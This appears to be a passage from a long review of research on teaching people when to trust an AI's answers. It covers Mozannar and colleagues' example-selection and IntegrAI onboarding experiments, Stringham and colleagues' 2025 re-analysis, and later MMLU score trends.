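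Suppose someone has seen the AI fail on a question about plants and succeed on one about politics. A new question about a botanist who became a senator has a similarity of 0.8 to the plant example and 0.6 to the politics example, and both are similar enough to affect the person's decision. The plant example outweighs the politics example because it is more similar, so the person overrides the AI. On a question about rivers, which resembles neither example, they rely on their prior belief about the AI.

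The model also treats the person's own skill at the task as fixed.

Mozannar and colleagues based the model on research into memory. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) found that a model in which people recall individual past outcomes predicted their choices better than one in which they keep a running estimate. Reminding people of a particular past choice also strongly influenced their next one. The study tested choices between rewards, so it is indirect evidence about how people judge an AI. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a related theory for AI that explains its answers, in which people first assume the AI shares their beliefs, then revise their expectations by comparing its explanation with the one they would have given. How much they revise depends on how similar the two explanations are.

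Other experiments give local learning mixed support. When Vafa and colleagues showed people a language model's answer to one question and asked about another chosen at random, most didn't change their expectations. Local learning predicts this if most pairs of questions are too dissimilar. But wrong answers had wider effects than right ones. A program trained on the responses estimated the chance of a change in expectations at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. A teacher might therefore expect an example of failure to change people's expectations about more questions than an example of success would.

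*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people apply what they learn about an AI in one topic to other topics. The 203 participants answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person, and two thirds of them then saw the true scores. Participants expected the AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the two had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. After one round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two in which they had been underestimating it. In the model, a bad result in art history should not affect what someone expects in maths.

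The same experiment gives some support to the paper's guess that, before any teaching, people hand a case to the AI when their own chance of error is high. Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to do about equally well whether they thought they themselves had done well or badly. Someone with that belief would use the AI mostly where they felt weak.

### Choosing the examples

The selection algorithm starts with a set of cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, it calculates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and therefore whether the person should override or accept the AI's answer. It then simulates a learner who follows the model above. It adds the example that would most reduce this learner's errors to the lesson, updates the simulated learner, and repeats until the lesson has m examples. This method is called greedy because it takes the largest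 immediate gain at every step.

The algorithm chooses each example along with the radius of a region around it. In the strictest version, every case inside the region must have the same best action, so the region extends only until it would include a case with a different one. A looser version without this requirement needed fewer examples in simulations, but its regions can contain exceptions and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

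Greedy selection, which at each step picks the example that corrects the most remaining errors, can miss the best set of examples. Suppose an untaught person makes 12 wrong decisions, in two groups of six. One example would correct all of the first group, another would correct all of the second, and a third would correct four decisions in each. If the algorithm can choose two examples, it starts with the third, which corrects eight errors. Its next choice can correct only two more, so two errors remain, whereas the first two examples together would have corrected all 12.

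Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost:

L(Dₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/e)·L(D*) + (1/e)·L(∅)

L is the number of errors the learner makes. Dₘ is the set of m examples that the algorithm chose, D* is the best possible set of that size, and ∅ means no teaching. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the algorithm's examples achieve at least 63% of the reduction in errors that the best set could achieve.

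In the worked example with 100 cases, a person who accepts everything makes 20 errors, and one who knows exactly where the AI fails makes 6. If the best set of examples could teach people exactly where the AI fails, a person taught with the algorithm's set would make at most about 11 errors.

The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an example never helps more after other examples than it would have before them. At any step, adding all m examples of the best set would close the remaining gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/m of it. The algorithm picks an example at least that good, so after m steps at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. An approximation is reasonable because finding the smallest set that reaches a given error level is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known that always finds it.

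The guarantee applies to the simulated learner, who adopts every region exactly as intended, and to errors on the same cases that the algorithm chose from. It can't be used to predict how much a real person will learn.

Simulations show the effect of a teacher who knows less. In one, the person was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below that of the best possible reliance rule.

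| What the teacher knew | Gap after 30 examples |
|---|---|
| No teaching, prior only | 16.7 |
| Everything about the learner | 6.4 |
| Everything except the prior | 6.9 |
| Everything, but the learner misjudged the radii | 9.7 |
| Everything except where the person errs | 13.5 |
| Neither, and the learner misjudged the radii | 15.1 |

Knowing where the person makes mistakes matters far more than knowing their prior, but estimates of their error rate on each topic could be off by 0.25 without noticeably reducing accuracy.

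Careful selection helps most when only a few examples can be shown. In a simulation with a real image classifier, the simulated person recognised six of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. Four examples chosen by the looser algorithm raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with 94.6% for four chosen only to be representative. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

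### The four teaching steps

After the algorithm chooses the examples, people go through the same steps for each one. In the experiment described below, one example is a passage about two genera of plants, with a question about which genus is native to more continents.

1. The person answers the question or presses a button to let the AI answer.
2. They see the correct answer and the AI's answer.
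3. They see two contrasting examples that mark the edge of the region. One, about citrus fruit, is the least similar case still inside it, and the AI gets it wrong. The other, about an aquifer in Nebraska, lies just outside, and the AI gets it right. They also see ten words typical of the region, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "flowering".
4. They write a rule that says what the region is and whether to trust the AI there.

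The contrasting examples are meant to prevent beliefs that are too broad or too narrow, which some of Marvin's players may have formed. A single failure on a plant question could mean that the AI is bad at plants, at science, or at comparing two things. The fruit question shows that the problem extends beyond flowers, and the aquifer question shows that it doesn't extend to all of nature. Writing down the rules is meant to help people remember them, and the rules stay on the screen when people start work.

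The last step does not fit well with the model of the learner, which assumes that people remember examples and have no explicit rules. Mozannar and colleagues cite a conjecture that people use rules for simple categories and remembered examples for hard ones, and the categories in their experiment were simple topics.

### The HotpotQA experiment

HotpotQA is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Answering them usually requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Mozannar and colleagues removed one supporting sentence from each passage, but never the one containing the answer. This made some questions impossible to answer with confidence and gave people a reason to want help.

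The researchers had hoped to use a real AI, one of the better programs for this dataset, but found only a few small regions where it did unusually badly. One was a group of questions about what two people or places have in common. They therefore simulated an AI whose errors would be easier to describe. They sorted the passages into 11 topics, including plants, films, soccer and politics, and randomly chose whether the AI would always be right or always be wrong on each topic. When it was wrong, it gave a plausible answer, such as an incorrect date. This design let them check whether people's rules were true, but it provides little evidence about teaching people to work with an AI whose errors are scattered.

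They recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups:

- The taught group went through the four steps with nine examples, each from a different topic. Two topics were left for the test.
- The LIME group got 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a program's answer. They solved nine, with feedback, and wrote a lesson after each. They then looked through the other nine. They saw highlighted words but no contrasting examples and no description of the region.
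- The untaught group went straight to the test but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The other two groups had to decide without seeing it.

Everyone then answered 15 test questions, seven that the AI got right and eight that it got wrong. Nobody was told during the test whether their answers were right. The untaught group could sometimes spot an AI mistake by comparing its answers with the passages, but no group had a proper chance to learn during use. The experiment therefore can't show whether onboarding works better than learning during use.

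The algorithm also chose its nine examples without information about the participants' skills or priors. MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant’s predictions?* quotes Mozannar describing a first step in which the researchers learn an expert's strengths and biases from past decisions. The experiment skipped that step, which the simulations suggest is important. The experiment was also a weak test of the selection method, because anyone who knew the topics could have picked one question from each by hand.

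### Who gained from the teaching

The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Paul David Hewson" and someone writes "Paul Hewson", both words are correct but one of the three required words is missing, so the score is 80. The table gives average scores, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall figure.

| Group | People | Overall F1 | F1 when using the AI | F1 when answering alone | AI used |
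|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, all | 50 | 58.2 ± 3.4 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 55.2% |
| Taught, accurate lessons | 25 | 62.8 ± 4.7 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 53.3% |
| Taught, inaccurate lessons | 25 | 53.5 ± 4.9 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 58.9% |
| LIME, all | 50 | 52.9 ± 3.4 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 45.4% |
| LIME, accurate lessons | 14 | 56.5 ± 6.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | 52.8% |
| LIME, inaccurate lessons | 36 | 52.0 ± 4.2 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 43.6% |
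| Untaught, saw AI's answers | 50 | 57.6 ± 3.4 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 48.9% |

The AI alone scored 46.7. Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure people working without it, so it is unknown whether any of these teams achieved synergy.

MIT News reports that people with accurate lessons were "right on 63 percent" of the examples, compared with 54% for those with inaccurate lessons and 57% for those who weren't taught. These percentages match the F1 scores of 62.8, 53.5 and 57.6, with the last rounded down. Because F1 gives partial credit, the share of fully correct answers can't exceed these scores and was probably lower.

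Overall, the taught group did no better than the untaught group. It scored 10 points higher when answering alone and 7 points lower when using the AI. Mozannar told MIT News that the similar totals mean taught people can simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. That reading is generous, since the taught group was clearly worse at choosing when to use the AI. According to the paper, part of the difference may be an artefact, because untaught participants who had already reached the same answer as the AI could press the button to avoid marking it by hand.

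The comparison with the LIME group is fairer, because neither group saw the AI's answers in advance. The taught group scored 5.3 points higher, with a margin of error of a little under 5 points, judging by the intervals. Half of the taught group wrote accurate lessons, compared with 28% of the LIME group. The groups differed in their examples, the contrasting cases and the description of each region, so it's unclear which of these helped.

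The researchers judged the lessons without seeing the writers' test results. They counted a lesson as accurate if its writer identified the right topic and whether the AI was good or bad at it. Half of the taught group, 25 people, missed this simple pattern even though the screen had shown them words typical of each topic. Of these, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

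People with accurate lessons scored 9 points higher than those without, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Their 5.2-point lead over the untaught group is less certain, because the margin of error is nearly 6 points.

Both comparisons have a bigger problem. The researchers randomly chose whom to teach, but whether those people learned depended partly on the people themselves. Someone who reads carefully will probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, even if the lessons don't help them.

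The scores give some reason to suspect this. Most of the 9-point gap comes from questions that people answered themselves. If those with accurate lessons had scored 60.6 on these questions, as the others did, their overall score would have been about 6 points lower. Knowing the AI's weak topics should change which questions people answer alone, but it shouldn't make them better at answering a given question. The same gap appears in the LIME group. But some topics were easier than others. On the two topics missing from the lessons, untaught people scored 85.0 when answering alone, compared with 54.4 on the other topics. If the AI happened to fail on easy topics, accurate lessons would have led people to answer alone on questions they could answer.

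A reading test before the lessons would have helped to separate these explanations. A fourth group that was not taught and did not see the AI's answers would also have helped, because comparing everyone who was taught with everyone in that group would avoid the sorting.

### Knowing a rule and following it

People with accurate lessons were not much better than chance at choosing when to use the AI. They scored 53.4 when they used it, compared with the 46.7 they could expect from pressing the button at random. They should have done very well, because the AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, and their rules, which were on the screen, were correct for nine of the 11 topics.

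From these averages, one can work out roughly how often each group used the AI.

| Group | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate lessons | 61% | 47% |
| Inaccurate lessons | 63% | 55% |
| Untaught, saw AI's answers | 61% | 39% |

Someone who followed a full set of correct rules would score 100% and 0%. If people with accurate lessons had done that, and had answered the other eight questions as well as the ones they chose to do alone, their overall F1 would have been about 86 instead of 62.8. This estimate is probably too high, since they may have kept the easier questions for themselves. Still, it suggests that not following their rules lowered their F1 by more than the difference in F1 between people with accurate lessons and people with inaccurate ones.

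The two missing topics can't explain much of this. When using the AI, the whole taught group scored 51.4 on topics they had studied and 43.0 on topics they hadn't, but there were too few of the latter to be sure of a difference.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may know a rule and still apply it incorrectly. To use "the AI is bad at films", a person has to recognise that a question is about films, which is harder if it concerns a singer who appeared in one. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found signs of this problem. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, produced by the 2023 successor to this method, and asked again.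 Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting the model's failures. But the accuracy of predictions fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seemed to apply the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them.

People may also have had good reason to break a rule. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know an AI is likely to be wrong and use it anyway because they can't solve the problem themselves. This could easily have happened with HotpotQA, where the passages were missing a sentence. A person with no idea of the answer loses nothing by pressing the button and saves time. Some of the 47% may therefore be harmless to team accuracy, even though it looks like overreliance.

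That can't explain why people with accurate lessons also made the opposite mistake, answering for themselves on roughly four in ten of the questions the AI would have got right. They may have felt sure of their own answer, or not have thought to check their rules. Participants didn't report, for each question, which rule applied and whether they could answer alone, so the experiment can't show whether they misapplied a rule or chose to ignore it.

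The gap also shows that the model of the learner is missing a step, because it assumes that people always act on a taught example when a new case is close enough. An algorithm that relies on this assumption will choose lessons for someone more consistent than the participants were. MIT News reports that the researchers were still puzzled about why people don't follow their own mental models and planned to study this further.

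## Teaching automatically written rules before use

In the 2022 experiment, half of the people taught by example wrote lessons that missed the AI's real weaknesses, so in 2023 Mozannar and colleagues stopped asking learners to work out the rules. Their new method, IntegrAI, finds groups of cases where people use an AI badly and has a language model describe each group in a sentence. It then teaches people the rule, such as to ignore the AI on highways at night. They also tested the lessons with real AI systems instead of planting the errors.

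### Finding where people rely on the AI wrongly

For each case, IntegrAI needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer people give without the AI, and whether people who have had no training use the AI's answer when they can see it. The last item measures people's prior, which the 2022 experiment left out.

Mozannar and colleagues then calculate how much a rule would improve on that prior:

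gain = errors under the prior − errors under the rule, counted over the cases in the region

Suppose a region holds 40 photographs of highways at night. The AI is right about 90% of them and people alone are right about 70%, but people who haven't been taught a rule use the AI's answer on only 10 of the 40. They get 9 of those 10 right and 21 of the other 30, for a total of 30. If they followed the rule "use the AI here", they would get 36 right, a gain of 6. If they already used the AI on all 40, teaching the rule would gain nothing, however accurate the AI was.

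To find such regions, a program converts each photograph or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. A region contains every case within a maximum distance of a central point. The algorithm chooses the centre, the maximum distance and the weight of each number. The AI's answer is also an input, so a rule can be limited to cases where, for example, the AI answers "no traffic light".

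Each region must be within set size limits, have a minimum gain, and have the same best action for most of its cases. The algorithm adds regions one at a time, and each new one must improve on those already chosen. Where regions overlap, the majority decides. Outside all regions, the person uses their prior, as in the 2022 model of the learner.

For the traffic-light experiment, Mozannar and colleagues collected answers and reliance decisions from 25 people for only 400 of 10,000 images. They trained a statistical model on these data and used it to predict the answers and decisions for the rest. The regions therefore mostly reflect where the model predicted that people would go wrong.

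They also tested whether IntegrAI could recover regions they had planted. They simulated a person and an AI, each 95% accurate in some regions and 60% accurate in others, then measured how well IntegrAI's groups matched the planted regions. Random grouping would score 0 and a perfect match would score 1. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions and 0.02 on road images, where it recovered almost nothing. The road-image problem is hard, as three older methods scored no higher than 0.05 on it.

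A set of regions can be useful even if it doesn't match the planted ones. Another simulation modeled a person who was right on about 80% of the road images and followed ten of IntegrAI's rules perfectly. The team was wrong on 17.8% of the images, versus 18.9% or 19.0% with the older methods. Following the rules perfectly therefore lowered the error rate by about 2 percentage points compared with the person working alone.

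### Putting a region into words

Learners can't use a list of numbers, so a language model describes each region in words. The model gets short captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a sentence meant to tell the two groups apart. The program then finds the case outside the region that fits the sentence best and the case inside that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks the model for a new sentence.

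In one example, the region contains highways at night with no cars. The first description mentions the highways, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions rarely record what is absent. The search then finds a city street at night with many cars, which is outside the region, and a clear highway at night, which is inside it. After two rounds, the description specifies a clear, uncongested highway at night.

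Cases from outside a set help keep its description from being too broad. For a set of pictures that all contained an apple, the language model wrote "fruit" when given only those pictures and "apple" when it could compare them with others. On average over many objects, though, the comparison improved the descriptions only slightly.

### The card and the lessons

Before any lessons, everyone who would work with the AI read what Mozannar and colleagues call a human-AI card. It describes the AI's inputs, outputs and training data, gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and lists kinds of cases on which the AI does unusually well or badly. The comparisons in these experiments therefore measure what lessons add to a card.

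The traffic-light card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. These figures are hard to use because someone who can see that an image has no traffic light doesn't need the AI.

A careful reader could still have inferred from the rules that the AI's "yes" was more reliable than its "no". About half of the images contained a light. If the AI was right on 86% of the images without a light and 78% overall, it must have been right on about 70% of the images with one. Its "yes" would then be right about 83% of the time. Its "no" would be right about 74% of the time, hardly better than the person's own 72%.

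The lessons came next, one for each region:

1. The person answers a case from the region, with the AI's answer on the screen and a button for using it.
2. They learn whether they were right and whether the AI was.
3. They learn that the case belongs to a larger group. They see the group's description, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, and a gallery of examples.

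After the last lesson, people repeated every lesson in which they had got the case wrong. Mozannar and colleagues compare this to the language-learning app Duolingo.

They also tested giving people the rules without the lessons. During the test, the screen could show a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, together with the description of the region. People then didn't have to remember the rule or work out whether it applied.

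### The traffic-light experiment

In the first task, people decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. The AI was an object detector that drew a box around any light it found and gave a confidence score. Each condition had about 50 people, recruited through the website Prolific, and each person judged 20 images per condition. The same people did the task alone and with only the card, in random order. Another group took the lessons and then worked both with and without recommendations. The figures after ± are standard errors.

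| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Pressed "Use AI Answer" (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 ± 0.7 | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5 ± 1.7 | – | 5.4 |
| With AI, card only | 77.2 ± 1.4 | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| With AI, card and lessons | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 25.5 | 5.9 |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 ± 1.4 | 66.5 | 7.6 |
| With AI, practice and feedback only | 80.4 ± 1.4 | 24.4 | 6.8 |
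| With AI, recommendations only | 81.4 ± 1.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 |

People who took the lessons were right 5.4 percentage points more often than those who had only the card (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Based on the standard errors, the true difference is between about 1.6 and 9.2 points. People who took the lessons and worked with the AI also scored higher than either people or the AI alone. This may be synergy, but their lead over people working alone is within the margin of error.

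It is less clear that the rules produced the gain. The "practice and feedback only" group did the first two steps of each lesson, on cases chosen by an older method, and never saw a description or a recommended action. This group scored 80.4%. The fair test is to compare it with the group that had the full lessons, which scored 2.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added a little or nothing. Mozannar and colleagues instead compare it with the card alone, and conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole effect because practice and feedback were not significantly better than the card.

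The descriptions give more reason for doubt. One region was described as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which covers nearly every photograph taken from a car. Another was outdoor scenes by day or night with several cars, traffic lights and signs, which again requires the person to know the answer already. Only one of the ten, mostly highways at night in clear weather, is at all like the rules the method is meant to produce. People would have struggled to sort images with the other nine.

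They may have learned from the pictures and the feedback instead. Practising on blurred images and then seeing the right answer could make anyone better at spotting a blurred traffic light, which would raise h in the formula for team accuracy without changing the reliance rule. The size of the gain fits this explanation. People pressed the button on 9% more of the images, so if the extra presses alone explained the gain, six in ten of them would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. That share seems high for an AI that was no more accurate than they were. But the number of presses is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people were told not to press the button if they had reached the AI's answer by themselves, and they could also copy the answer by hand or change which images they used the button on.

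When asked afterwards how they had decided, people who had been taught the rules mentioned things like the type of road and the presence of cars more often than the other group did. This is weak evidence that the taught group remembered some of the rules, because it comes from a language model's summary of the two groups' replies.

When people who had taken the lessons also saw the recommendations on the screen, they used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, up from 25.5% without the recommendations. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the AI's own 79.0% and 2.7 points lower than without the recommendations. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in use of the AI's answer is too large for that. These people evidently could follow a rule when it appeared beside the image, but following it did not make them more accurate.

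### The exam questions

The second task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The AI was GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT at its 2022 launch, and it explained each answer in one sentence. Mozannar and colleagues chose five subjects where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between. People took seven lessons and answered 15 questions per condition. The researchers lacked the money to include a group that got only practice and feedback.

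| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Pressed "Use AI Answer" (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9 ± 0.6 | – | – |
| Person alone | 52.8 ± 2.2 | – | 30.6 |
| With AI, card only | 75.0 ± 1.7 | 40.0 | 23.6 |
| With AI, card and lessons | 74.4 ± 1.7 | 40.6 | 21.0 |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 73.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 | 22.9 |
| With AI, recommendations only | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 34.2 | 29.5 |

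The lessons made no visible difference. Given the standard errors, the true effect could range from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the null result. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, which left few questions where a person should override it. Its explanations also often showed that it had no answer, so people didn't need a lesson to distrust it in those cases. For example, it replied to one question about a president that it couldn't answer without more information about which president the question meant.

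A third reason may be that the lessons repeated the card at greater length. The card's list of strong and weak areas came from the labels attached to each case, and the main label on an MMLU question is its subject. If the MMLU card followed the same format as the traffic-light card, people in the card-only group had already read which subjects GPT-3.5 was bad at. The descriptions in the lessons were mostly subjects too, such as marketing, psychology, sociology and US politics.

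People given recommendations without lessons scored 69.8%, about 5 points below those with only the card, and took 6 seconds longer per question. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Mozannar suggests that recommendations alone confuse people and derail their thinking, and that people dislike being told what to do. The article presents the harm as a general result, but it appeared only on the exam questions, where the corrected p-value is 0.101. On the traffic lights, people with recommendations alone did 4 points better than those with only the card. Both differences could be chance.

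Some of the recommendations were bad. One screenshot of the experiment shows a question about which trait a child will probably inherit from its father. GPT-3.5 correctly picks a gap in the teeth and gives a sensible reason. The recommendation above its answer is to ignore the AI, on the grounds that it is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". A person who noticed that the AI was right would have had to spend time deciding whether to disregard the AI or the recommendation.

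### Were there patterns worth teaching?

The null result could mean that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern simple enough to teach. Stringham and colleagues looked into this in December 2025, and began by defining what makes a group of cases worth a lesson:

coverage = AI errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = AI errors in the group ÷ AI correct answers in the group

Coverage is high when a lesson warns people about a large share of the AI's mistakes, and the error ratio is high when the warning is seldom a false alarm. A lesson needs both. In the hypothetical set of 100 cases from the start, the AI made 20 errors, all in a region of 25 cases, so a lesson about that region would have high coverage and a high error ratio.

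| Cases the lesson covers | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 0.25 |
| The region and 25 others | 100% | 0.67 |
| Exactly the region | 100% | 4 |
| Only 10 of the region's cases, 8 of them errors | 40% | 4 |

Stringham and colleagues counted a group as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They chose this cutoff for their own analysis and stress that the right cutoff depends on the stakes. An error ratio of 0.33 might deserve a warning in medicine.

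The right cutoff also depends on the person, whom neither measure takes into account. An AI with error ratio e is right 1/(1 + e) of the time. Someone who is right with probability p should override it only when that is below p, which means when

e > (1 − p)/p

For a person who is right two thirds of the time, this gives 0.5. For someone who is right 90% of the time, it gives 0.11, so lessons about much rarer errors would help them. For the participants in the MMLU experiment, who averaged 52.8% accuracy on their own, it gives 0.89. If they had overridden GPT-3.5 on a group with an error ratio of 0.5, they would have replaced answers that were right 67% of the time with their own, which were right about half the time.

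With the 0.5 cutoff, GPT-3.5 had teachable patterns on MMLU. All five maths subjects met the cutoff, so a single rule, "Don't use GPT-3.5 for maths", would have covered every maths error. Two of the health subjects met it, and they accounted for 36.7% of the health errors.

Stringham and colleagues also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted into 49 skills. On these problems, GPT-3.5 had five teachable skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024, had one, which covered 11.2%. The researchers excluded one skill with 0% accuracy from these counts as an outlier, although a skill that the AI always fails would be the easiest to teach.

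A learner has only one skill to remember for GPT-4o, but remembering it helps less because 89% of the model's errors fall outside that skill. Two researchers who ran the same teaching experiment, one with each model, could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether teaching works.

### Did the 2023 method find them?

Stringham and colleagues already knew which skills and subjects the AI was weak in, so they could check whether automatic methods would find these weaknesses. They gave each method the AI's errors and the number of patterns to look for. Another language model, o3-mini, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely the method's best description matched each known pattern. The researchers compared its ratings with a human judge's for one method, and they differed by only 0.05 on average. A description rated 4 was good enough to teach, while one rated 3 often left out something important.

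IntegrAI averaged between 2.40 and 3.25. The simplest alternative, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers at once and asking what they had in common, averaged 4.47 on the MMLU maths subjects. IntegrAI averaged 2.40 on those subjects, or 3.07 when it also had the AI's written reasoning. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI described complex mathematical problem-solving, which could fit almost any maths problem. The simpler method named field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, which a student would recognise in a question. The gap was smaller on the school problems, and the two methods tied at 3.00 on GPT-4o's single pattern.

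The comparison is a little unfair to IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues built to find cases where people misuse an AI. Stringham and colleagues had to switch that part off so that it would look only for AI errors. The ratings also credit a method for each known pattern it finds without penalising false ones. Still, the low ratings and the vague descriptions in the traffic-light lessons make poor descriptions a likely reason for weak results, since a learner can memorise "complex problem-solving" and still not know when to ignore the AI.

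### Asking people to predict the AI's failures

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the 2023 experiment was also wrong to measure team accuracy, which depends on how well people can answer the questions. A lesson about the AI doesn't change that. So before and after giving 20 people the 2023 lessons on MMLU, they asked only whether each person would use the AI on a question, would not, or was uncertain.

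Eighteen of the 20 people improved (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was 0.88 times the standard deviation of individual improvements (d = 0.88). Scores rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 points on average, and those with one gained 11.

No group answered twice without lessons, and the questions were the same both times, so some people might have changed their answers because they read the questions again or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried Prolific, but in a pilot with six people, many of the written reasons were nonsense or ignored the instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited doctoral students in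 their own field and those students' friends, who could ask questions if something was unclear. This makes the data cleaner, but the 2023 participants came from Prolific and quite possibly never learned what the doctoral students learned.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Stringham and colleagues appear to have graded people by what the lessons taught rather than by whether GPT-3.5 got each question right. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the rules, so the correct response was that no rule applied. Nobody could know this before seeing the rules, and the score on these questions rose from 0% to 63% after the lessons. If they counted as a quarter of the total, they alone raised the average by about 16 points, which is most of the improvement. Recognising when a rule doesn't apply is a useful skill, but this gain is weak evidence that people got better at predicting failures.

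The lessons made people worse on four subjects: moral scenarios, machine learning, statistics and anatomy. The descriptions name none of these subjects, and their wording seems to be the reason for the decline. One description covered sociology, where GPT-3.5 was reliable. People expected it to fail on 16 of the questions about moral scenarios before the lessons but on only 3 afterwards, presumably because those questions looked like sociology to them. Another description covered mathematical and quantitative questions, where GPT-3.5 was weak, and probably misled people in the same way about machine learning and about statistics, where scores fell from 50% to 31%. Scores on anatomy fell from 50% to 40%.

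### When a correct mental model changes nothing

Whatever the retest's flaws, its reason for separating the two measures is sound. For example, on 20 abstract algebra questions with four possible answers each, the AI gets 8 right, while a person who knows no algebra would get 5 on average by guessing.

Before the lesson, this person accepts all the AI's answers and scores 8. The lesson correctly teaches them that the AI fails on most algebra questions, but accepting its answers is still the best they can do, so their score stays at 8. They would do well on a test of predicting the AI's failures, but their team accuracy would not change. If they followed a rule to ignore the AI on algebra, their score would drop to 5. A mathematician who gets 14 of the questions right alone could learn the same fact and gain 6 by acting on it.

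The knowledge can still help the first person outside an experiment, where they could ask the mathematician, look the answer up, or avoid making any important decision that depends on it. A test that requires an answer to every question and allows no outside help doesn't measure this benefit. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who know that they shouldn't use an AI but can't do the task themselves.

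This explains less of the 2023 null result than it might seem to. IntegrAI looks for regions where people would do better by changing what they do, so in principle it recommends ignoring the AI only where people are more accurate. But that is true for the average person, and an individual might know nothing about the subject. People may also have failed to learn the rules, or the rules may have added nothing to what they had already learned from the card and the AI's explanations. The 2023 experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't record what people expected of the AI on each question.

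The retest is also an imperfect measure of what people expect from the AI. Participants said whether they would use the AI, and someone who expects it to fail but has no better option might honestly answer yes. That answer would be marked wrong even though the person's mental model is correct, which is the same objection that Stringham and colleagues raise against team accuracy. Asking "Will the AI get this right?" would avoid this problem. If researchers asked this before each decision and also measured how well people did alone on each subject, they could find out whether people failed to learn the lesson or learned it but couldn't use it.

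### MMLU since GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 scored 69% when Mozannar and colleagues tested it on their MMLU questions, but both that score and the model's weak subjects are now out of date. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that scores on the full test rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for human experts. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scores 94.0%. Developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without one. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, the 15 leading models score 87% or above, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026).

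Lessons about an AI's errors can improve team accuracy less when the AI makes fewer errors. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 made about 27 errors per 100 questions. Participants who answered 52.8% of questions correctly could have corrected about 14 of those errors if they had known exactly which answers were wrong. With an AI that makes 6 errors per 100, they could correct about 3, and probably fewer, because questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. To repeat the experiment with a current model, researchers would need harder questions and participants who can answer some of the ones the model gets wrong.

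## Descriptions given before use, then tested by experience

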